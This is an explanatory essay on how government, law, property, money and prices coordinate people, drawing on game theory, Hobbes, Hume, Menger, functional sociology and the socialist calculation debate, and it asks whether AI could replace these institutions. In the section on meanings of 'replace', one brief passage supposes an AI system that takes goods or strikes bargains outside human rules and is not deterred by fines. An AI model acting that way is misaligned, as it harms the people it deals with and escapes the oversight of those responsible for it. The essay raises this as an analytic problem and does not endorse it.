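# Government, law and markets as ways of coordinating people, and whether AI could replace them

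## What institutions do, and three ways AI might replace them

Institutions such as government, law, money and markets are lasting sets of shared rules, written and unwritten, that structure how people deal with each other. They let strangers trade, share roads and pay for schools without negotiating the terms each time. Philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about how such rules arose and why people follow them. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has added the practical question of how much of this coordination could be done by software instead.

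Someone stops at a market stall in an unfamiliar town and buys twenty oranges for $3. The buyer and seller do not discuss what a dollar is worth. The buyer does not ask for proof that the seller owns the fruit, and the seller does not ask where the buyer got the money. They do not negotiate what should happen if half the oranges are rotten inside, because most countries have a law of sale that covers faulty goods. The buyer only has to decide whether the oranges are worth $3 to them, and the exchange takes less than a minute.

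Institutions automate dealings between people by replacing negotiation with rules that both sides already know. People can break these rules, but mostly they follow them without much thought. The economist Douglass North's *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990) quotes the anthropologist Elizabeth Colson, who studied the Tonga of southern Africa: "Rules do not solve all problems; they only simplify life." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people who keep to a norm that has worked reasonably well before save the effort of devising a strategy for each new situation.

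Much of the effort that institutions save ordinary people moves to specialists. North, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992), lists lawyers, bankers, accountants, clerks, foremen, managers and politicians among the people who produce nothing that individuals consume. He estimates that the part of such work that passes through markets made up 45 percent of the gross national product of the United States in 1970. The orange buyer is quick because many other people do this work. Asking whether AI could replace institutions means asking about both this work and the rules themselves, and the answers may well differ.

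### Rules and players

In *What Are Institutions?*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2006) quotes North's 1990 definition of institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction", or more loosely the rules of the game. In North's terms, organisations such as firms, political parties, trade unions and universities are the players. Hodgson objects that an organisation has its own rules about who belongs to it, who is in charge and who answers to whom, so it must be a kind of institution too. North essentially accepted this in a letter of 2002. The distinction is still useful. A country's court system is an institution, and the court in a particular town is an organisation that works within it. A government could staff that court entirely with software and leave the court system much as it was.

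A convention is a rule that could just as well have been different. Some groups greet each other with a handshake, some with a bow and some with a kiss on the cheek, and any of these works if the group settles on one. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account arguably still the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out its conditions. In some recurring situation, everyone behaves in a certain way and expects the others to do so. Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible outcomes, and wants everyone to conform provided that nearly everyone does. Some other way of behaving would have served instead. All this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Critics find this last condition too intellectual. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined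 an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language, yet speak it by convention.

Norms are harder to follow than conventions because they often require some sacrifice. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm, such as honesty, only while they expect that enough others follow it and that enough others think people ought to. Laws are the rules that courts enforce, although Hodgson counts a law as a rule only once people customarily obey it, so a speed limit that many drivers ignore might not qualify. An institution usually combines conventions, norms and laws. With money, for example, the choice of which tokens to use is a convention, not passing on a note one knows to be fake is a norm, and the ban on forgery is a law.

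### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two problems that institutions deal with. In one, two drivers approach each other on an empty road. Each cell of the table lists the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
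| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, because each person does best by matching the other. If both keep left, a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, and the same holds if both keep right. A pattern of behaviour is called a Nash equilibrium if no one can gain by departing from it alone. This game has two, both drivers keeping left and both keeping right, plus a worse one in which each driver tosses a coin. The payoffs are the same on the left as on the right, so something outside the table has to determine which side people use, such as a law or simply what people did last year. Drivers will then mostly follow the rule without being forced to, because breaking it risks a crash.

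An equilibrium can be bad. The World Bank's *Improving governance is key to ensuring equitable growth in developing countries* (2017) gives the example of a bank in a time of distress. Depositors have good reason to leave their money in the bank, but if they believe others will withdraw theirs, they rush to do the same and the bank fails.

The other problem is harder. Suppose the orange buyer orders by post from a seller in another country. The buyer can send real or forged banknotes, and the seller can send good or rotten oranges before seeing the money.

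| | Seller is honest | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is honest** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The buyer gets 5 by cheating an honest seller and 3 by being honest with one. If the seller cheats, the buyer gets 1 by cheating too and 0 by being honest. The buyer therefore does better by cheating whatever the seller does, and the same is true of the seller. The only equilibrium is for both to cheat and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

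Suppose a court fines anyone who cheats an amount *F*. Cheating an honest partner then yields 5 − *F*, compared with 3 for being honest, and cheating a cheat yields 1 − *F*, compared with 0. Any fine above 2 therefore makes honesty the better choice whatever the other party does. This assumes the court catches every cheat. If it catches only one in ten, the expected loss is *F*/10, so the fine must exceed 20 to have the same effect.

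Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation works differently, because people who share it and expect others to follow it come to prefer following it themselves. This turns the dilemma into a coordination game. Everyone being honest becomes an equilibrium, but everyone cheating remains one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an honest community that a large group of thieves moves into. In time, people stop expecting honesty and see no reason to practise it. A large enough fine doesn't depend on trust between buyer and seller, but it requires a court with the power to collect it, and people then have to worry about what else the holders of that power will do. According to North, the state in early modern Europe was as often a source of insecurity for merchants as a protector of their property.

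### What it costs to deal

Courts, inspections and contracts all take resources. Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and making sure both sides keep to them. Ronald Coase, whose work North builds on, pointed out that markets reach the efficient results described in textbooks only when there are no transaction costs, so institutions matter when these costs are large.

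North traces the costs first to measurement and then to the size of the market. The orange buyer pays for a number of oranges but wants juice, flavour and vitamin C, which are harder to check. Among relatives, friends and regular customers, loyalty and the prospect of further business restrain cheating. Strangers lack these restraints, so they need fuller contracts. In *Institutions* (1991), North uses game theory to make the same point. People usually gain by cooperating when the same few deal repeatedly and know each other's record, but cooperation is hard to sustain when they are many, unknown to each other and unlikely to meet again. A purchase from a stranger has all these unfavourable features, so it depends on enforcement by a third party, which is never perfect or free.

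North adds one more influence, people's beliefs about whether the rules are fair. He thinks these beliefs matter because measuring and enforcing are expensive; if both were cheap, what people thought of the rules would matter very little. An uncomfortable implication of this view is that AI software that made monitoring nearly free would also make public consent less necessary. Hodgson, by contrast, holds that people obey laws partly because the legal system has acquired moral authority, and not only because they fear sanctions. The games can't show which view is right, because their payoffs already include whatever people feel about the rules.

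### Five jobs

The World Bank names commitment, coordination and cooperation as the core functions of institutions. Two more functions are useful for judging what AI might take over: handling information and settling disputes.

Institutions select one pattern among several that would work, such as which side of the road to drive on or which currency to use. This may be the easier part of a larger task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* observes that the underlying problem on the road is collisions, and that the choice between left and right arises only because both solve it equally well.

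Institutions also gather information that no one person has. The orange seller may not know about a frost in distant orchards, but the wholesale price will have risen because of it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this central to the case for markets. North draws a wider lesson from Hayek, that since no one knows the right solution in advance, a society needs rules that let many people try things and drop what fails.

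A promise, good or bad, is a credible commitment when breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. The World Bank's examples of failed commitments include governments that spend a windfall instead of saving it, and leaders who back out of peace agreements because nothing binds them.

Even honest people may dispute what they agreed to. Courts settle some of these disputes, though fewer than lawyers tend to think. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied how rural residents of Shasta County, California, dealt with damage by stray livestock, and found that they almost never took legal action, relying instead on an elaborate set of informal rules.

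The last job is paying for things everyone uses. A street lamp also lights the way for people who paid nothing towards it, so each resident gains by leaving the others to pay. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the whole town as players. The usual remedy is taxes, with penalties for people who don't pay them. The World Bank notes that people comply less when they feel short-changed, for instance by poor public services.

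Institutions may do these jobs badly, and may not have been set up to do them. North expects people to arrange the rules for their own benefit, and thinks the resulting rules have held back growth for most of history. If piracy brings the highest returns in a society, its organisations will learn to be better pirates. Even if an AI system could do a job more efficiently than the present arrangement, those who gain from that arrangement might have the power to block the replacement.

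### Three meanings of "replace"

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as searching, negotiating and paying, with little supervision. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. "Replacing an institution" with either one can mean three different things.

AI may fill a post inside an institution. When the buyer complains of rotten oranges, an AI system decides the claim instead of a magistrate. The law of sale, the right of appeal and the officers who collect the money all remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an institution of this type as a structure of roles occupied by people. It distinguishes what makes up a court, such as its judges, from what keeps it in existence, such as the public's acceptance of its authority. Software could take over the judge's role without gaining that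 acceptance. It would also need legitimacy, which means that people have reason to accept its decisions even when they disagree with them. Accurate rulings may or may not be enough to earn it.

AI may instead make the institution's mechanism unnecessary. If a scanner at the stall could detect rot under the peel, the buyer would have little use for a rule about it. More ambitiously, a planning system might know enough about harvests and people's preferences to send oranges where people want them without using prices. North's reasoning lends this some support, since institutions matter largely because measurement and enforcement are costly. But the two games suggest that intelligence alone cannot replace institutions. However intelligent they are, two drivers with no shared history and no way to communicate cannot work out which side to take. If they can talk, they are already relying on language,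 which Hodgson, following the philosopher John Searle, treats as the institution that all others presuppose. In the prisoner's dilemma, greater intelligence does not reduce a player's reason to cheat. It can make cheating easier to detect, but someone still has to penalize it.

Or AI may act outside the institution, taking goods or striking bargains without regard to human rules, whether or not it has displaced anyone. A fine deters only a player who counts it as a loss. For an AI system that owns nothing and is indifferent to punishment, *F* is zero, so the system again gets 5 for cheating an honest partner and 3 for dealing honestly. Courts can still penalize the people who run the system, if those people can be found and can control it.

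AI agents might also build up their own institutions, and philosophers' disagreements about money bear on whether these would count as institutions. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* explains Searle's view that a piece of paper is money because people collectively recognise it as money. The philosophers Francesco Guala and Seumas Miller reply that its use as a medium of exchange is enough to make it money. If they are right, a token that only AI agents used as payment could be money.

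## Early explanations of government, property and money, from Hobbes to functional sociology

The best-known early explanations of government, property and money disagree about how much planning these institutions required. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people could not rely on each other until they had set up a ruler able to punish them. David Hume and Carl Menger thought property and money could spread without a plan, as people learned what worked. Sociologists later explained institutions by their benefits to a group, but the philosopher Jon Elster objected that a benefit alone does not explain an institution. By the same reasoning, using AI to provide an institution's benefit in another way would undermine the institution only if that benefit was what kept it going.

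### Hobbes and the need for a ruler

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes asks what life would be like without government and how people could get out of that condition. He starts, in chapter 13, from the claim that people are roughly equal in ability. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of friends. This rough equality gives people equal hopes of getting what they want, and when two of them want something they cannot share, they become enemies.

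Fear makes this much worse. Someone who plants a field must expect others to band together and take it, and whoever takes it then faces the same danger. The safest course is to strike first and keep subduing others until no one left is a threat. Even people who would be content with a small holding have to do this, because a few others enjoy conquest for its own sake and would soon become more powerful than them. People also fight over reputation, down to "a word, a smile, a different opinion". The result is a war of everyone against everyone. Hobbes counts the lasting danger of fighting as war, even when no one is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days and not a single shower. While the danger lasts, there is no point in farming or building, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

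In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes explains why people cannot end their conflict simply by agreeing to stop. If two people exchange promises and one has to act first, that person has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Any reasonable suspicion therefore makes the agreement void. If a power above both of them can compel performance, the suspicion is no longer reasonable and the agreement binds.

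The remedy is for everyone to agree with everyone else to hand over their right to govern themselves to one person or assembly, on condition that the others do the same. This sovereign punishes people who break their agreements. According to *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the penalty must be greater than the benefit people expect from the breach. The fine *F* in the sale of oranges by post must meet the same condition. Hobbes thinks property also begins with the sovereign, since without one people own only what they can hold on to.

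Hobbes considers why bees and ants can live together without a ruler. His answer is that among them, each one's private good is also the common good. Humans, by contrast, compete for status, think they could govern better than their rulers, and can talk each other into discontent. By this reasoning, AI agents that all pursued one shared goal would have less need for a ruler among themselves.

Hobbes's argument has a gap, because if promises are void without an enforcer, the promise that creates the enforcer looks void as well. He also describes a second way of founding a state, in which a conqueror spares the people who submit. The conqueror can already enforce their promise when they make it, which removes the problem but also most of the appeal of founding government on agreement. When people instead found a state by mutual agreement, they make their promises to each other and not with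 the sovereign, so they have no promise to hold the sovereign to.

Hobbes further weakens his case that promises need a government to enforce them when he answers "the fool", who asks why anyone should keep an agreement when breaking it is to their advantage. He replies that no one survives a state of war without allies, and that others will accept a known cheat as an ally only by mistake. This is sensible, but if a bad reputation can lose people their allies where there is no government, then some promises hold without one.

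Hobbes's evidence is mostly everyday behaviour. People lock their doors at night even where there are laws and armed officers, which suggests that they distrust their neighbours. He concedes that the war of all against all never existed everywhere, but believes that many peoples in America lived in it and that countries slide towards it in civil war.

### Hume's rowers and farmers

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), starts from similar facts and explains how property arises without a ruler or a contract. People care most about themselves, then about family and friends, and least about strangers. No one can steal another person's peace of mind, and a thief gains nothing by injuring someone's body. But a thief can use stolen possessions as well as their owner could, and there are not enough possessions to go round.

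Hume argues that each person can see that leaving others' goods alone benefits him, provided the others do the same. Once people have made this clear to each other, they act on it, like two people who row a boat together without having promised to. The rule about property develops slowly, as people experience the trouble that comes from breaking it. Hume thinks languages and the use of gold and silver as money arose in the same way. David Lewis's account of convention owes a good deal to Hume's.

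Property is a harder case than rowing. A rower who stops pulling sends the boat round in circles and gains nothing, but someone who takes a neighbour's tools gains the tools. Hume replied that people have to judge the practice of respecting property as a whole. A single honest act can do harm, such as returning a fortune to a miser, yet everyone would be worse off if the practice collapsed. This explains why people want the practice to survive, but not why they would pass up a theft too small to endanger it. Hume returned to the problem in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagined a "sensible knave" who generally keeps the rules but breaks them when it is safe. He admitted that it would be difficult to find an answer the knave would accept.

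In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Suppose the farmer who receives a day's help gains 3 and the one who gives it loses 1. If both help, each gains 2 overall. But the farmer who is helped first gains 3 if he doesn't return the help, so he has no reason to return it. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, and both lose their harvests.

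Hume's solution is the phrase "I promise". Anyone who says it accepts that they will never be trusted again if they break their word. A farmer who breaks the promise saves 1 now but loses 2 in every later year in which the farmers would have helped each other. The penalty works only if the farmers expect to meet again or if other people hear about the breach, which is why Douglass North thought trade between strangers was so difficult.

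Hume also claims that people with no experience of society could not make promises even if they could read each other's minds. They would see each other's intentions, but an intention doesn't oblige anyone to act, and people can change their minds. On this view, AI agents that could inspect each other's current plans would still need something to deter them from changing those plans.

In *Of the source of allegiance*, Hume also disagrees with Hobbes about how government began. He argues that small societies with few possessions can keep the peace without government, because there is little worth stealing. The first governments grew out of wars between societies, when people needed a commander. Hume's example is the American peoples who obeyed a captain only in wartime. Later, growing wealth made theft more tempting, and people in large societies lost sight of their long-term interest in keeping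 the rules. They then needed magistrates to enforce the existing rules about property and promises. Government could also organise large shared works, and *Notes on Hume's Treatise* quotes Hume's list of bridges, harbours, ramparts, canals, fleets and armies.

Hume also denies that people obey governments because they promised to. He says that most people, if asked when they had consented, would find the question strange and say they were born to obey. In *Essays, Moral, Political and Literary*, he adds that early peoples plainly made no explicit agreement of general submission and could not have conceived of one. This is a strong objection to consent as a description of what happened, but a weaker one to Hobbes's claim that people without a ruler would have reason to set one up. Hobbes and Hume both cite the peoples of America, on thin evidence, to support opposite conclusions. Such claims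 about the first states could be tested only with later archaeology.

Hume is clearer than Hobbes about what would make an institution unnecessary. He argued that rules of property would be useless if nature supplied everything people wanted, or if people cared about strangers as much as about themselves. No one needs to divide up the air, for example, and close friends often share what they have. By this standard, AI would not make property rules unnecessary just by making most goods cheap, as long as people still competed for land or anything else in short supply.

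### Menger on how money could start

Hume mentions money only in passing. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), the Austrian economist Menger works out how it could have begun. He wanted to know why people give up useful goods for metal disks they cannot use. Writers since Plato and Aristotle had explained this by law or general agreement. Menger replies that such an important event, repeated in many places, would have left a record, and that no trustworthy one exists. That argument is weak if money is older than writing, but his own account of how money began is better.

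Menger's puzzle involves three traders whose wants do not match. Suppose they are a fruit grower, a smith and a weaver.

| | Has | Wants |
|---|---|---|
| **Grower** | Oranges | A knife |
| **Smith** | A knife | Cloth |
| **Weaver** | Cloth | Oranges |

No two of them can make a swap that suits both. The grower can still get the knife by trading for the weaver's cloth and passing it to the smith, but only by knowing that the smith wants cloth. A grower who doesn't know this does better to accept something that most people want, such as salt, because someone will probably accept it in trade.

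Menger calls this quality saleableness, meaning how easily the owner can sell a good at any convenient time for close to the going price. Corn sells at once with little loss, but the owner of astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts may have to wait a long time or accept a very low price. Goods are more saleable if many people want them and they are easy to divide, carry and store.

When people accept salt in order to trade it away later, they make it even easier to sell. Suppose that in a large market 10 traders in every 100 want salt for their own use and 5 want cloth. Someone selling salt has to approach 10 traders on average to find a taker, and someone selling cloth has to approach 20. If 15 more traders in every 100 notice the difference and begin accepting salt to trade away, the average for salt falls to 4 while cloth stays at 20. The next trader then has even more reason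 to choose salt.

A few sharp traders see this first, and they gain even if nobody else treats salt as money. Others see them doing well and copy them. Gold and silver eventually became money in most places because they are scarce, durable, divisible and wanted almost everywhere. Governments did not create money, but they later made it easier to use. Their coins save people the trouble of weighing and testing metal, and they can settle which competing currency counts as legal payment.

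Menger shows that people could have arrived at money without a plan, but not that they did. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey wrote in 1985 that no one had ever described a pure barter economy, let alone the emergence of money from one. The feedback doesn't depend on that history, and it favors whatever money people already use. Few people accept a new token at first, even if it is technically better, so AI agents choosing a currency would have good reason to stay with dollars.

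### Explaining institutions by what they do for a group

Menger explains money by what individual traders gain from it. A functional explanation accounts for an institution by what it does for a whole group. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), warned that showing what an institution is useful for does not show how it arose, and told sociologists to investigate its cause and its function separately. He thought the two could still be connected, as they are in punishment. People punish crimes because crimes offend strong feelings that they share, and punishment keeps those feelings strong, since they would soon weaken if crimes went unpunished.

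The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski went further, arguing in the 1920s that every custom performs some vital function. He had lived among the Trobriand Islanders, off New Guinea. They used no magic when they fished in the calm lagoon, where the catch was reliable, but performed elaborate rites before fishing in the open sea, which was dangerous and uncertain. He concluded that magic gives people confidence where skill cannot guarantee the result.

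The American sociologist Robert Merton doubted that every custom is useful, and pointed out that a custom may help one group while harming another. *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949) separates manifest functions, which participants intend and recognise, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. The Hopi of Arizona, for example, hold ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies don't change the weather, but they bring scattered people together and may strengthen the group.

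Merton also applied this to the political machines of American cities, party organisations that traded jobs and favours for votes. He argued that the machines, which reformers saw only as corrupt, also helped poor residents without the prying questions that official agencies asked, and that attempts to abolish a machine would fail unless something else provided this help. A government that replaces a local office with software could have the same problem, because it will probably list only the office's manifest tasks.

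### Elster's conditions and Cohen's reply

Bringing people together may be a good result of the rain ceremonies, but it doesn't yet explain why the Hopi hold them. Elster accused functional sociologists of relying on what he called Merton's principle. According to AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, the principle is that if a social phenomenon has beneficial consequences that are unintended and unrecognised, those consequences also explain it. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), Elster asks for more. An institution's function for a group explains the institution only under five conditions:

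1. The benefit is an effect of the institution.
2. The benefit is good for the group.
3. The people who produce the institution do not intend the benefit.
4. The group does not recognise the benefit, or does not see that the institution causes it.
5. The benefit maintains the institution through a causal loop that passes through the group.

The third and fourth conditions set aside cases in which people keep an institution because they know it helps them. Elster accepted those as ordinary explanations by purpose. Functional writers tend to skip the fifth condition. A market would meet it if firms set prices by rules of thumb, without knowing which rules raise profits, and firms with good rules grew while the others went bankrupt. After some years most firms would use good rules because those rules are profitable, although no one chose them for that reason. In biology, natural selection provides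 this kind of loop quite generally. Elster argued that societies have no equally general mechanism, so social scientists have to find the loop in each case.

The criticism was aimed mainly at Marxism. The philosopher G. A. Cohen read Marx as saying that societies have the economic structures they do because those structures help production develop. According to The New York Review of Books, Elster objected that this makes no sense as an explanation until someone shows how individuals' economic and political choices bring the result about.

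Cohen replied that a functional explanation does not make an effect precede its cause, because the institution is explained by a fact that holds beforehand, that it would be beneficial if it existed. If institutions of some type regularly appear where they would be beneficial, that is evidence for the explanation. Cohen accepted that some mechanism must exist, but denied that anyone has to know it before they can reasonably accept the explanation. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that animals have certain organs because the organs are useful, even though they were wrong about how this came about.

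Elster answered that such a regularity might have another cause. Suppose courts appear in just those towns where they would help trade. Perhaps rich towns have both more trade to protect and more money to pay judges, so the courts are explained by wealth rather than by their usefulness. Cohen is right that evidence for a functional explanation can come before anyone knows the mechanism. But naturalists had thousands of species to compare, while historians have far fewer societies, many of which copied each other, so Elster's demand for a mechanism is the safer rule for institutions.

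The older accounts do unevenly when held to it.

| Account | Do people intend or recognise the benefit to the group? | What keeps the institution going? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes on government | Yes, both | Fear of punishment |
| Hume on property | They recognise it, but act for their own gain | Each person's interest in others' restraint |
| Menger on money | Not at first | Wider acceptance makes money more useful to accept |
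| Durkheim on punishment | Not necessarily | Punishment renews the feelings that lead to it |
| Malinowski on fishing magic | No | Not shown |
| Merton on rain ceremonies | No | Not shown |

Durkheim's account has the right form, but it needs evidence that shared feelings fade when crimes go unpunished. The other two functional accounts are incomplete without evidence, for example, that crews who performed the rites caught more fish and other crews copied them, or that Hopi villages that dropped the ceremonies broke up. The political machine does have a feedback loop, since residents voted for the people who helped them. But the residents knew they were getting help, so self-interest explains their votes without latent functions.

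The same is true of property in Hume's account, but this does not weaken his account. Hume traces the rules of justice to self-love, and says that they benefit the public although their inventors did not intend this. He thus explains the rules by each person's own gain, which gives Elster the individual choices he asks for. Menger comes closest to meeting all five conditions, at least for the early stages of money. A trader who accepts salt need not know or care that this makes trade easier for everyone, yet easier trade gives the next trader a reason to accept salt too.

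## The dispute over planning an economy, 1920 to 1973

Menger had explained how money could arise without a plan. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises, an economist of the same Austrian school, argued that planners could not run a modern economy sensibly without market prices. The Polish socialist Oskar Lange replied that a government board could find suitable prices by trial and error. Friedrich Hayek answered that such a board would lack much of the knowledge that people use when they trade. Their dispute was the first serious argument about whether calculation could replace an institution. Planners in the Soviet bloc and Chile later tried to do some of their planning with computers, but none of these projects settled the dispute.

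### Mises and the missing prices

When Mises wrote, governments had just directed whole industries during a world war, and some socialists wanted to do without money. Friedrich Engels had expected society to plan simply by counting the hours of labour in each product. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath wanted to plan in quantities of actual goods.

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) granted that a socialist state could hand out coupons for food, clothes and tobacco, and that people would swap what they did not want. If one cigar traded for five cigarettes, officials would learn something about what to produce. People could even use money for these swaps. But the state would own all the mines, machines and raw materials, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices.

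Mises gave the example of a new railway. It would make transport cheaper, but building it would use labour, iron, coal and machines that other projects also need. If one route takes 1,000 more tonnes of iron and another takes 50,000 more hours of work, planners cannot tell which is cheaper without a common unit for iron and labour. Market prices provide one, because the price of iron reflects what its other users will pay for it. Mises thought planners could easily choose their ends, such as 1,000 hectolitres of wine rather than 500 of oil. He thought the hard part was finding the least wasteful means, when most factories make things that only other factories use.

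Hours of labour would not work as the unit. Mises imagined two products, P and Q, made with a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. P takes eight hours of direct work and two units of the material, and Q takes nine hours and one unit. Both count as ten hours of labour, but P uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is scarce. A count of hours also does not show how much more an hour of skilled work is worth than an hour of unskilled work.

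He also considered letting state enterprises charge each other, but argued that when a coal enterprise supplies an iron enterprise, no real price can form unless each owns its means of production, and then the system is no longer socialist. He defended this claim much less fully than the need for a common unit, and this is the claim Lange attacked.

Mises allowed one exception. If nothing ever changed, planners could keep the pattern of production they inherited from the market. He thought this possible only in theory, because conditions always change and socialism itself would change people's incomes and therefore what they bought.

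### Lange's trial and error

Economists already had some reason to think that prices did not strictly need a market. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that the right prices are the solution to a set of simultaneous equations describing what people want and what producers can make. Pareto did not expect anyone to solve them. In *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), Hayek quotes Pareto's count of 70,699 equations for just 100 people and 700 goods, enough to determine how much of each good each person gets (70,000 quantities) and the price of every good in terms of one of them (699 prices). In a 1935 essay reprinted in the book, Hayek estimated that planners in an advanced economy would face hundreds of thousands of equations at every moment and could not solve them in a lifetime.

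Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, proposed to find the prices without solving the equations. Consumers would spend their incomes as they liked, and workers would choose their jobs. The state would own the factories, and a Central Planning Board would announce prices for the machines and materials that factories buy from each other. Managers would have to treat these prices as fixed, produce in the cheapest way, and expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up.

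Suppose the good is tin. At a price of *p*, factories want 100 − 2*p* tonnes and mines supply 3*p* tonnes. The board starts at a price of 10 and raises it each round by a tenth of the shortage.

| Round | Price | Demand | Supply | Shortage | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 65 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 62.5 | 56.25 | 6.25 | 19.375 |

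The price approaches 20, at which factories want 60 tonnes and mines supply 60. The board can find this price by watching the shortage, without knowing either formula.

However, the price may never settle if the board changes it too much at a time. If the board changed the price by four tenths of the shortage, the price would rise from 10 to 30, create a surplus of 50 tonnes, and fall back to 10, over and over. With larger steps, the swings would grow. The largest safe step depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices, which the board does not know in advance. Lange acknowledged thirty years later that he had simply assumed the process would settle down.

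Jacek Kochanowicz, introducing a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, explains that Lange preferred this to a real market because he thought incomes would be more equal, with nobody living off capital, and long-term investment would not follow short-term swings of opinion. Lange also suggested that the planners put up a statue of Mises in their great hall, in gratitude for making socialists take the problem seriously.

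### Hayek's reply

In a 1940 review, Hayek accepted that trial and error could come close to the right prices if nothing else changed. But suppose a tin mine closes just as the price reaches 18.75, and supply falls from 3*p* to 2*p*. The right price is now 25, and the board is further from it than it was from the old one in round 2. In a market, the price moves when buyers and sellers hear about the mine. The board has to wait for reports, check them and notify every manager, and by then something else may have changed. Hayek complained that Lange never made clear how long each price was supposed to last.

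Hayek had two further objections. The first was that factories, ships and much machinery are made to order and rarely twice in the same form, so there is no general shortage or surplus for the board to observe, and it would have to examine each contract. The second would apply even if the board got every price right. Managers would be spending the state's money, and officials would have to decide whether a manager who made a loss had been careless or had taken a sensible risk that went badly. Hayek expected managers to favour safe projects as a result.

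Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explains more generally what prices do. His example is also tin. Somewhere in the world a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a valuable new use for it. People who already use tin need not know which of these has happened. In the example above, closing the mine raises the price from 20 to 25. If the mine had stayed open and a new use had added 25 tonnes to demand, the price would also have risen to 25, where 125 − 2*p* equals 3*p*. Either way, existing users cut their use from 60 tonnes to 50. Some of them switch to substitutes, which become more expensive, so the users of those substitutes also use less. Thousands of people, only a handful of whom know the cause, adjust in roughly the right direction.

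The other half of Hayek's argument is that people know things a planner does not. He granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But a shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. A factory manager may know of an idle machine. Hayek called this knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He thought it as useful to society as knowing a better technique, although people tended to look down on those who profit from it.

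Such knowledge is hard to send to a central office. Statisticians must group things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Some of the knowledge does not exist as a list of facts. In the 1935 essay, Hayek observed that much of what an engineer knows is a way of thinking that produces solutions to new problems. Later writers called this tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot readily put into words or figures. Planners would face a similar difficulty with consumers, because they would need to know what people would buy at every combination of prices, including many that nobody has ever seen.

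Hayek said that the data for the whole economy are never "given" to a single mind. If an economist knew everyone's wants and resources, the best use of the resources would follow by logic. In a real economy nobody has all those facts, so the problem is how to make good use of knowledge that is spread among many people. His solution was to leave decisions to the person on the spot, who could learn from prices what they needed to know about the rest of the economy.

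The argument is very strong against planners who issue orders based on statistics, but weaker against Lange's original scheme, in which managers on the spot also decide what to produce and how. How fast and how finely a board could adjust prices is still disputed, as is who should bear the losses. Hayek called the difference in speed between a board and a market a matter of practical judgement, though he had little doubt about the answer. Better communications could narrow that difference, but officials would still have to judge how much risk a manager should take with other people's money.

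Neither Hayek nor Mises thought market prices include everything that matters. Mises noted that someone calculating the profit from a waterworks would leave out the beauty of the waterfall it spoiled, except perhaps by counting lost tourism. He thought people could weigh such things separately.

### Computing an answer and obtaining the data

The dispute involved two problems that are easy to confuse: finding out the numbers and calculating prices from them. In the tin example, anyone who knows the numbers 100, 2 and 3 can calculate the price of 20 with a line of algebra. A faster computer can do the same for millions of goods, but it cannot find out the numbers.

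In 1935 Hayek argued that collecting the data needed to plan an economy was already beyond human capacity. He then raised a second problem, the time it would take to solve the equations. H. D. Dickinson, an English socialist economist, believed that two or three thousand equations would be enough and that planners could solve them, but he gave up the idea because the data would keep changing. The equations have since become far easier to solve, which is why *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reopened the debate, and why some people now argue that AI could overcome the data problem too.

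### Planning inside firms

Market economies contain a great deal of planning. When an employee moves from one department to another, it is usually because a manager ordered it, not because wages changed. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, treated this use of orders in place of prices as the distinguishing mark of a firm. He asked why firms exist at all if prices coordinate people so well.

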